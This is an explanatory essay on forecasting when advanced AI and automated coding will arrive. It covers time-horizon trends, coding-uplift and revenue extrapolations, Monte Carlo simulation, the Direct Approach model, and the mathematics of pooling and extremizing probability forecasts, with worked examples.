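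Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Systems crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend fitted over those years may overstate how fast time horizons will grow.

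This can't be the whole explanation for the fast trend, though. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the easy stretch, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. Two points with wide error bars are weak evidence, but that pace is far closer to 89 days than to 196.

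The sharpest public argument about curve shapes concerned the 2025 model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave heavy weight to the accelerating case, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The waits on such a curve form a geometric series, so n doublings take

first doubling time × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

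As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds ten times the first doubling time. With a first doubling of 4 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it started. The critique's central complaint was that the forecast then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on the measured horizon. In the working-year example, for instance, starting from one minute instead of 16 hours delays the date by 40 months on a steady exponential, but by only 12 months on the accelerating curve. According to the critique, the accelerating curve also had little justification and matched METR's past measurements poorly when extended backwards.

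Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended giving substantial weight to accelerating growth. He argued that an AI that can do any task people can do, however long, has in effect an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He also thought that later doublings may require fewer new skills, since someone who can run a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year one.

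His argument is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point before such an AI exists. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right size for it, and the date depends on both. By August 2026 the group itself counted this disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, because reasonable people could disagree about the trend's shape and get vastly different predictions.

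### Whether the measure tracks the milestone

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether a model has succeeded. METR reports that models perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead. In the November tests, Newsroom America reports, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research includes both work that a computer can check and work that it can't, and a trend in checkable tasks may be weak evidence of progress on the rest.

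Naam has tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. He finds that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 9 minutes in real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. A fixed ratio of that size would mean a delay of about five doublings, or some 20 months on the fast trend and three years on the slow one. But Naam argues that the ratio is growing, in which case the benchmark's doubling time is too short to use for real work.

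This is open to some doubt, because researchers choose which tasks to give an AI, and if they choose harder ones as the systems improve, the measured success rate will lag behind the real improvement. The size of the correction also depends on how the forecaster set the threshold. Someone who requires a one-year horizon for automated coding, when most coding tasks take hours or days, has probably already allowed for the messiness of real work, so adding Naam's five doublings would count the same problem twice.

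### Coding uplift and revenue

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as once calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". By August 2026 the project's forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift instead. They reasoned that an AI that makes engineers 20 or 30 times as productive is recognisably close to replacing them, whereas a one-year time horizon could mean many things.

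An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially:

time to AC = doubling time of (uplift − 1) × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and 20x at AC. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

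| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The threshold was the biggest problem for the time-horizon method, but it now matters least, and the main problem is estimating the present level. The table's values of 1.04x, 1.2x and 4x all come from the evidence Kokotajlo used to choose 2x, and they put AC anywhere from 2027 to 2030.

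The two low values come from a METR study of software developers. METR itself thought the results were biased downward, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. AI Futures Project therefore treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. The developers also weren't staff at a leading AI company with access to its newest models.

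The 4x is the geometric mean of the answers in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. They use the strongest tools all day, but they were estimating their own speed, which people do badly. In a METR trial published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kokotajlo's remaining figure was a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the speed-up of all AI research labor at 1.7x. Outsiders can't check this estimate, and the speed-up for coding alone is presumably higher.

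The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They argue that staff exaggeration doesn't matter as long as it hasn't increased. But the 1.25x was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a different survey. If the first figure had been 1.5x, the raw doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, so his trend extrapolation includes other people's opinions.

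By October, Anthropic staff were reporting speed-ups of as much as 12x in informal Slack polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If 12x is taken at face value, the formula leaves less than one doubling to go and puts AC four months away. METR, which had spent the autumn examining the company's data, considered these polls very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the speed-up of the whole company.

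METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That figure can't simply replace the 2x in Kokotajlo's calculation, because it measures the pace of progress, which depends on computing power and experiments as well as coding. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

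A reader's comment under the August update makes the more basic objection that engineers with AI may work 20 times as fast and still be indispensable, if the AI's output is worth nothing without them. A company in that position would not dismiss them. The group's full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so that AI eventually does every task alone. The group's reason for this assumption is that a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some important tasks to humans for ever.

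The third measure, revenue, has the advantage that companies record it. The forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it reaches AC. If, for illustration, that is 100 times its present revenue, getting there would take two years at tenfold growth a year. The forecasters expect a slowdown and use a current growth rate of five to seven times a year. If that rate held, it would take between 2.4 and 2.9 years.

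Linking revenue to capability rather than directly to dates lets the forecast change if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, neither of which is a good measure of whether AI can program. In August, all three methods gave similar dates for AC.

### From uncertain inputs to a distribution

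Each calculation so far produces one date from one set of inputs. To get a distribution, a forecaster gives every input a range and has a computer repeat the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input at random from its range. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation, and the AI Futures Project uses it with its model. The share of runs that reach the threshold by the end of 2028 is the cumulative probability for 2028, and the share that never reach it is the probability of "never".

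Take the uplift calculation again. Suppose the doubling time has a median of 5 months and an 80% range of 3.5 to 7, and the number of doublings needed has a median of 4.25 and an 80% range of 3 to 6. (The ranges are invented, and both inputs follow lognormal distributions, which are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.) If the two are independent, the results are:

| | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
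|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Median | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 90th percentile | 35 months | July 2029 |

The distribution has a longer tail on the late side than the early side because the forecast multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings remaining. A slow doubling time therefore adds the most delay when many doublings remain. AI Futures Project says the late tail in its own model is also long because growth in computing power and research staff slows in later years, so the same uncertainty about capability spreads over more calendar time.

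Setting both inputs to their optimistic values gives 11 months, and setting both to their pessimistic values gives 42. People sometimes report this range as the 80% interval, which is correct if the inputs are perfectly linked. They would be linked if whatever makes doublings fast also means that fewer are needed. If the inputs are independent, the range is too wide, since the chance that both fall below their 10th percentiles is only 1%. Many simulations draw inputs independently because it is easier, and their intervals are too narrow when the inputs are linked.

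The computer can also choose the curve's shape at random, say a steady exponential in 60% of runs, an accelerating one in 25% and one that levels off in the rest. The AI Futures Project similarly mixes the results of its time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, using weights that each forecaster sets. Sampling can't add a possibility that the model leaves out, so a model with no branch in which advanced AI never arrives will give that outcome a probability of zero, even after ten thousand runs.

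### Expert opinion inside a trend model

Forecasters can also take the input ranges from a panel of experts, which can change the forecast. An early comparison used the Direct Approach, a model of when transformative AI will arrive that Epoch AI published in 2023.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes how Epoch built its model. Epoch assumes that an AI is as competent as a human scientist if a judge can't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's over the length of a typical paper. It used scaling laws, the measured relation between a language model's training computation and its performance, to estimate how much computation an AI would need to pass this test with an ideal judge. It then lowered the estimate because human judges are slower to tell the writing apart. Both the size of this adjustment and the required length of text are uncertain, so the result is a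 distribution over the computation needed. Epoch ruled out amounts that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, then combined the rest with projections of spending, hardware and algorithmic efficiency to get a distribution of dates.

Rose Hadshar, with the Forecasting Research Institute, reran the model with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. She changed only the inputs that the tournament had covered:

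| Input or result | Epoch | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, in powers of ten a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.2 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $60 million (2024) | $35 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median arrival | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |

(Convergence Analysis gives 2033 as the median with Epoch's inputs. The model's output varies from run to run, and Hadshar averaged five.)

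Changing the inputs to the same model moves the median by 29 years. Spending growth accounts for the largest share of the difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, but less than two and a half at Epoch's lowest rate.

The forecasters' inputs now look too low. Superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was less than Epoch's estimate for 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a later paper by Epoch staff, found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, faster than the top of Epoch's own range. At that pace, costs grow almost as much in three years as they would between 2024 and 2050 at 11% a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about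 every eight months. This is 0.45 powers of ten a year, in the middle of Epoch's range and about twice the top of the experts' range.

The comparison is a little unfair to the tournament's participants. They finished in October 2022, before much of the research that Epoch used, and their question on algorithms was about image recognition. Better inputs also don't show that the Direct Approach is right, since its main assumption, about indistinguishable writing, is still disputed.

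The superforecasters' own estimates are another reason not to record 2065 as their view. After the tournament, the median superforecaster directly estimated a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model with superforecasters' inputs gave 53%. For experts, the figures were 16% and 65%. The participants had supplied numbers for spending and algorithms without accepting the model's assumptions about how those lead to transformative AI. A pool that includes the 2065 forecast should list it as Epoch's model with superforecasters' inputs, next to the superforecasters' own 3.75%.

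## Rules for pooling several forecasts into one

As an illustration, suppose that two sources forecast the same milestone. One extrapolates a trend and gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The other uses base rates from the history of technology and gives a 2% chance by the same date. With equal weights, the usual pooling rules give results ranging from 7% to 31%.

### What each rule does to 2% and 60%

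Write p1 to pn for the probabilities from n sources and w1 to wn for their weights, which add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

pooled probability = w1 × p1 + … + wn × pn

With equal weights, 2% and 60% average to 31%.

The geometric mean of odds averages on a different scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% becomes 1.5 and 2% becomes about 0.0204. The rule raises each source's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and converts back:

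pooled odds = o1^w1 × … × on^wn

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The pooled odds for the two sources are the square root of 1.5 × 0.0204, or 0.175, which is a probability of 15%. This is the same as averaging the log odds, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Many papers call this method geometric or logarithmic pooling.

The median is the middle value, or the midpoint if there are only two. Outliers have little effect on it. With a third source at 10%, the median is 10%, and it stays at 10% if the trend source rises from 60% to 95%.

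Averaging of dates (or of quantiles) works along the other axis. For each level of cumulative probability q, it averages the dates at which the sources reach that level:

pooled date(q) = w1 × date1(q) + … + wn × daten(q)

This rule needs whole distributions, so it can't do anything with two probabilities for 2030.

Extremizing is a correction after pooling. It raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. A variant pushes it away from a base rate b instead:

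new log odds = log odds of b + d × (pooled log odds − log odds of b)

The reference point can change the direction of the correction. With d = 1.5, extremizing away from 50% lowers the pooled 15% to 7%, while extremizing away from a base rate of 5% raises it to 24%.

| Rule, with equal weights | 2% and 60% | 2%, 10% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 31% | 24% |
| Median | 31% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 13% |
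| The same, extremized away from 50% (d = 1.5) | 7% | 6% |
| The same, extremized away from 5% (d = 1.5) | 24% | 20% |

The rules often agree much more closely than this. When the researcher Jaime Sevilla simulated sets of ten forecasts that mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds typically differed by no more than three percentage points. With forecasts between 0.7% and 99.2%, the difference reached 18 points. Forecasts of whether advanced AI will arrive in the next few years often resemble the wider-ranging sets.

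### One sound source, or several with part of the evidence

Suppose that exactly one of the two methods is sound and that each is equally likely to be the one. The law of total probability then settles the matter:

P(arrival by 2030) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 2% = 31%

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* bases much of its argument on a situation in which one expert is well calibrated and has used all the available information, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. The pooled forecast should then depend little on how extreme the low forecast is. If the base-rate source gave 0.02% instead of 2%, the average probability would fall only from 31% to 30%, because there would still be a 50% chance that the 60% forecast was right. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 15% to under 2%.

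Both sources may be sound but each based on only part of the evidence. Evidence multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If both sources started from 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the trend source's evidence must have multiplied those odds by 13.5 to reach 60%, and the other source's evidence must have divided them by about 5.4 to reach 2%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, they can be combined by multiplying 1/9 by 13.5 and dividing by 5.4, which gives odds of about 0.28, or a probability of 22%. If the sources had started from 50%, the same two forecasts would imply 3%.

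The correct pooled forecast depends on the probability the experts started from, which the plain averaging rules ignore. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, their combined evidence implies 10%. If they started from 10%, it implies 50%. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds give 25% in both cases.

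Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe the geometric mean of odds as averaging the experts' evidence, which makes it responsive to strong evidence. In one of their examples, an expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Each expert has apparently ruled out a different outcome, so the third should be nearly certain. Geometric pooling gives it about 95%, while linear pooling gives it 50%.

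Averaging forecasts understates the combined evidence when the sources have seen different things, because independent evidence should add up. This is the usual reason for extremizing, which means moving the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that forecasters hold different information and that each moves towards 50% to allow for what they don't know. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, report a proof that the weighted average of probabilities is underconfident, and that the proof has been extended to every rule whose result stays within the range of the individual forecasts.

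In the example with a shared start of 10%, extremizing away from 10% with d = 2 gives exactly 22%. More generally, when extremizing away from a shared starting point, d should equal n if the n sources have independent evidence and 1 if their evidence is identical. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) models how the best amount of extremizing depends on the overlap in forecasters' information. Most AI forecasters read the same charts and each other's posts, which is a reason to keep d close to 1.

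Even that refinement can fail. The philosopher Toby Ord imagines three players who are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, with the highest card winning. Players A and B look at their own cards, and each says that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the king, so C must hold it, and the right probability is 100%. We can't derive this with a formula whose only inputs are the two 50% forecasts.

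Real sources rarely fit either story exactly. Rival models with incompatible assumptions are closer to the first, and people who have weighed everything they know are closer to the second. The trend and base-rate sources could belong to either, depending on whether the forecaster thinks only one method can be right or both carry some information.

### The formal arguments

Three formal results often come up in this dispute, and each turns out to depend on which of the two stories is true.

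Some pooling rules give different results depending on whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasts put the chance that AI will arrive by 2030 at 2% and 60%, and then news comes that everyone agrees is three times as probable if AI will arrive by then as if it won't. The news triples the odds in each forecast, raising 2% to 6% and 60% to 82%. The geometric mean of odds gives 34% whether updating comes before or after pooling, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. The linear pool lacks this property and gives 44% if updating comes first and 57% if pooling comes first.

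Defenders of the linear pool reply that the inconsistency comes from not updating the weights. Suppose the news had a 60% chance of appearing if AI arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance otherwise. The trend source's forecast then implies a 44% chance of the news, and the base-rate source's implies 21%. If one source is right and nobody knows which, the news should raise the trend source's weight from 50% to 68%. With the new weights, the linear pool gives 57% whether the forecasts are pooled before or after the update. This is a good reply when only one source is right and the weights are each source's probability of being that one, but it is weaker when the weights mean something else.

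Geometric pooling can, under some conditions, match what a Bayesian would conclude from everybody's evidence together. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove this for people who share a prior, receive private information and announce their new probabilities, provided that everyone reveals their probabilities for every possible state of the world. Earlier work had shown that when people share a prior and update on private information in this way, the linear pool can't match the Bayesian answer except in trivial cases.

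Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate the difference between linear and geometric pooling with two tosses of a coin. Two people start with a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails, so between them they know the sequence. Geometric pooling gives heads-then-tails a probability of 1, because it is the only sequence that both people still consider possible. Linear pooling gives it only 1/3, and gives 1/3 each to two heads and two tails, which their combined evidence rules out.

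Geometric pooling works here because a probability of zero from any one source makes the pooled probability zero. In other cases, people usually consider this a defect, because one careless source can ruin the pooled forecast. If the base-rate source gave a one-in-a-million chance of arrival by 2030, the geometric mean of odds would be about 0.1%, even if that estimate was poorly reasoned.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also doubt that the theorem is much use in practice. Harmonic pooling, a third kind of average, passes the same test, so the theorem doesn't single out the geometric rule. Anyone who reveals a probability for every possible sequence has also in effect revealed their evidence, which the listener could use directly.

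Geometric pooling does less well when forecasters report probabilities for hypotheses, as they normally do. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and another sees 30 heads in a different 100 tosses of the same coin. Pooling their beliefs about the coin's bias geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, when the full evidence is 100 heads in 200. The pooled belief is centred correctly but gives the evidence only half the weight it should. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a stronger version of the rule restores the full weight, but it counts old evidence again each time people pool.

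The main formal argument for the linear pool is about betting. Extend the two forecasts to later years as follows:

| | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | After 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate source | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Trend source | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Linear pool | 31% | 23% | 46% |
| Geometric pool | 26% | 42% | 32% |

Each entry in the last row is the square root of the product of the two probabilities for that period, rescaled so that the row totals 100%. With only two periods, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

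The geometric pool gives a 42% chance that AI arrives in 2031–2050, which is higher than either source's forecast. Someone who adopted it would consider 42 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AI arrives in that period. Under either source's forecast, the ticket is worth at most 38 cents, so the buyer has an expected loss. *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) proves that anyone who adopts a pool that isn't linear will accept some set of bets with an expected loss under every source's forecast, and that no one who adopts a linear pool will.

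The 42-cent price is reasonable if the base-rate source has strong evidence against an early date and the trend source has strong evidence against a late one. Together, their evidence makes the middle period more likely than either source's forecast alone suggests. If only one source is sound, the ticket is worth what that source's forecast implies, which is less than 42 cents whichever source it is.

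The same table shows a second problem. Splitting "later" into two periods raises the geometric pool's chance of arrival by 2030 from 15% to 26%, even though neither source's probability for 2030 has changed. Pooling each period as a separate yes-or-no question avoids this, but the results may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers three experts, each of whom gives 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the linear pool gives each a third.

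According to *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022), plain averaging is the only method guaranteed to be more accurate in expectation than picking a source at random. But Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, show that the best method depends on how accuracy is measured. The quadratic score, which penalizes the squared error, leads to linear pooling, while the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, leads to geometric pooling.

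In the running example, whether or not AI arrives by 2030, the linear pool beats a random pick by 0.084 on the quadratic score, and the geometric mean of odds beats it by 0.31 on the logarithmic score. But if AI does arrive, a forecast of 15% gets a worse quadratic score than a random pick would. The disagreement about how to pool forecasts therefore becomes mostly a disagreement about which score to use. Someone has a reason to use log odds if they think the difference between 0.01% and 1% matters a great deal, but not if they would round both to zero.

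### Tests on questions with known answers

The best-known test is in Satopää, Baron and colleagues' *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), which compared rules for combining more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. An extremized geometric mean of odds did best, and even without extremizing, the geometric mean beat the linear pool and the median. Critics object that the researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose the extremizing factor. A much smaller experiment by David Seaver in 1978, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found little difference between the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds. But his participants' probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules hardly differ.

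Sevilla ran a larger comparison on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. In the results below, newer forecasts carry more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better on both scores.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
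| Linear pool, extremized (d = 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (d = 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Forecasting 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The geometric mean of odds beats the linear pool on both scores, including the quadratic score, which should favor the linear pool. But it averages log odds, which usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, so it has an advantage whenever the crowd is underconfident. In the extremized rows, when each rule uses its best extremizing factor, the gap in the logarithmic score shrinks from 0.022 to 0.005. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from being more extreme, which a forecaster can also achieve by extremizing the linear pool.

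The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved as "yes". The extremizing factor in that row comes from theory. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden imagined an adversary who tries to make the pooled forecast as bad as possible by choosing what each expert knows. The adversary must respect diminishing returns, meaning that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. Ord's card game breaks this condition. The best factor against this adversary rises towards 1.73 as the number of experts grows. Neyman and Roughgarden's proof concerned estimates of quantities and squared error, so Sevilla was stretching it when he applied it to log odds. Neyman told him that the factor should ultimately come from data.

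A factor chosen in advance relies less on hindsight, but using 36% as the reference point still does, because nobody knew in advance that this share of the questions would resolve as "yes". With 50% as the reference point instead, the theoretical factor scores 0.111 and 0.351, about the same as the factor picked to fit the data.

Later data weakened the case for extremizing. Metaculus estimated that its crowd was underconfident by 22% before 2020 but by only 4% afterwards, so a factor that corrected the older forecasts would tend to overcorrect newer ones. One forecaster tested extremizing by taking the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions and applying it to the next ones. Over about 200 questions, the results were almost the same as those of the unextremized geometric mean and the median. On a more recent set of 330 questions, the Brier scores were 0.094 for the linear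 pool, 0.091 for the median and 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but the gaps were smaller.

These tests are only modest evidence about pooling AI timelines. A typical Metaculus question in the early comparisons had about 78 forecasters, and the answer was known fairly soon. Someone pooling arrival forecasts may have five sources, some of them models, and no record of how accurate any of them is over decades. The tests give some reason to prefer log odds for pooling human judgments, but they don't address the argument about rival models of which only one is sound.

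### Pooling whole distributions

Choosing a pooling rule is harder when the forecasts are dates. Suppose source A has a median at the start of 2029 and an 80% interval from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031. Source B has a median at the start of 2060 and an 80% interval from 2050 to 2070. Both distributions are bell curves, and the sources have equal weight.

| Rule | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
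|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging of dates | Mid-2038 | Mid-2044 | Mid-2050 |
| Linear pool | Late 2027 | Early 2034 | Mid-2066 |
| Geometric mean of odds, applied to each year's cumulative probability | Early 2032 | Early 2034 | Mid-2035 |
| Geometric pool, applied to the probability of each date | Mid-2027 | Early 2030 | Start of 2033 |

Averaging the dates puts 80% of the probability between mid-2038 and mid-2050, a period that is unlikely under both sources' forecasts even though the result looks like a sensible compromise. Source A's forecast gives that period almost no probability, and source B's gives it 11%.

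The linear pool keeps two peaks, one around 2029 and one around 2060, with very little probability between them. Its median, 2034, is nearly meaningless because the cumulative probability barely rises between the start of 2033, when it is just under 50%, and the start of 2040, when it is just over. Moving five percentage points of weight from one source to the other would shift the median to 2031 or 2049, depending on the direction. Reporting only the median hides the two peaks, so an accurate summary would be "around 2029 or around 2060".

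The strangest result is in the third row, which puts 87% of the probability between the start of 2032 and the start of 2036, a period to which A gives 3% and B gives 0.1%. By 2034, A's probability that AI has arrived is near 100% and B's is near 0%. These extremes cancel, and the pooled probability rises from near 0% to near 100% within a few years. With two equally weighted sources, this rule and the linear pool always have the same median, because both reach 50% in the year when the two probabilities add up to 100%. In the last row, the pooled forecast is close to A's, because A's narrow curve puts far less probability on the 2040s than B's wide curve puts on 2030.

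Bell curves exaggerate these effects because their tails are so thin. But fitted curves can also have tails that are too thin, and pooling by log odds is very sensitive to tails. It therefore helps to plot the pooled distribution and check whether any source gives much probability to the range where most of the pooled probability lies.

A linear pool of two conflicting forecasts can have two peaks even when the evidence supports a value in between. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's coin example, the pool peaks near a 30% and a 70% chance of heads, while the combined evidence points to 50%. A middle value makes sense when the two sources are noisy measurements of the same thing, such as two estimates of one doubling time. But a 2029 forecast and a 2060 forecast usually disagree about whether the current trend leads to the milestone at all, and then the truth is probably near one of them. Averaging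 dates is therefore safest when the sources already roughly agree. It fails when a high chance of "never" leaves a source without a median date.

Extremizing causes a different problem for dates, because it makes the cumulative curve steeper around the median regardless of what the sources know. The invented forecast used earlier has its median at the end of 2034. Extremizing each cumulative probability away from 50% with d = 1.5 lowers the probability of arrival by the end of 2029 from 20% to 11%, raises the probability of arrival by the end of 2064 from 90% to 96%, and lowers the probability of "never" from 8% to 2.5%. The median stays the same, but the 80% interval shrinks from about 36 years to 26.

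If the sources hold separate pieces of evidence that all point to early arrival, the combined chance of arrival by 2029 should rise, but this correction lowers it. Extremizing away from a separate base rate for each year would at least move the forecast in a direction that reflects the evidence. But there is little agreement on those base rates for AI, and someone with a fixed opinion could choose them to get the answer they want. It seems better not to extremize most arrival forecasts.

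### Epoch's two pools

Epoch AI used both main rules in its 2023 review and gave a reason for each. The review's forecasts are long out of date, but its method is still a useful example.

Epoch pooled five models linearly. One, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", estimated how much computation transformative AI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. Another, Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", used little more than how many years and how much effort had gone into AI without success. Epoch reasoned that the law of total probability applies because each model starts from different assumptions, with a model's weight representing the probability that its assumptions are right. Epoch separately pooled a survey and the forecasts of two groups and two individuals. These were all-things-considered judgments, so it used the geometric mean of odds to combine their information.

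| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgments, geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

The two pooling rules explain very little of the 44-year gap between the medians for the judgments and the models. Most of it comes from the sources, because three of the five models gave no more than a 21% chance of arrival by 2100. Using Epoch's published figures and the weights its staff chose, the judgments combine to a 57% chance of arrival by 2050 under either the linear pool or the geometric mean of odds. The models combine to about 51% by 2100 under either rule. (Epoch reports 54% because its own calculation uses fitted curves.) The rule makes more difference to the models' chance by 2050, which is about 29% under the linear pool and 24% under the geometric mean of odds.

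Epoch's argument for pooling the models linearly, based on the law of total probability, is only partly convincing. The law requires exactly one set of assumptions to be true, but several of these models could be partly right, or all of them could be wrong. One of the five models forecast the emulation of a human brain on a computer, which is a separate route to advanced AI, so its probability has to be combined differently. If biological anchors gives a 47% chance by 2050, brain emulation gives 25%, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%, whereas any average of the two is below 47%.

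Epoch did not merge its two pools into a single forecast. Merging them would have needed some care, because Cotra and Karnofsky had used some of the same models to form their judgments.

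## What weights mean, how to choose them and how far they move the result

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to supply the weights for its two pools. They estimated how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, and that each person's or group's forecasts were well calibrated on this problem. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Epoch rescaled the answers to add up to 100% and averaged them across the staff.

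### What a weight stands for

If a weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are right, the weights can add up to less than 100%, because every model may be wrong. Rescaling them to total 100% leaves out that possibility. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 50% chance that one of Epoch's five models is right. With the staff's average weights, the models give about a 29% chance of advanced AI by 2050. If this person would put the chance at 60% if all five models are wrong, their overall forecast is 44%. If they would put it at 5%, their overall forecast is 17%. A pool of models therefore needs a "none of these" entry with its own forecast.

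A weight for calibration depends on a forecaster's record, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. In the set of Metaculus questions where 36% resolved as "yes", someone who answered 36% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but given no information about which questions were more likely to resolve that way.

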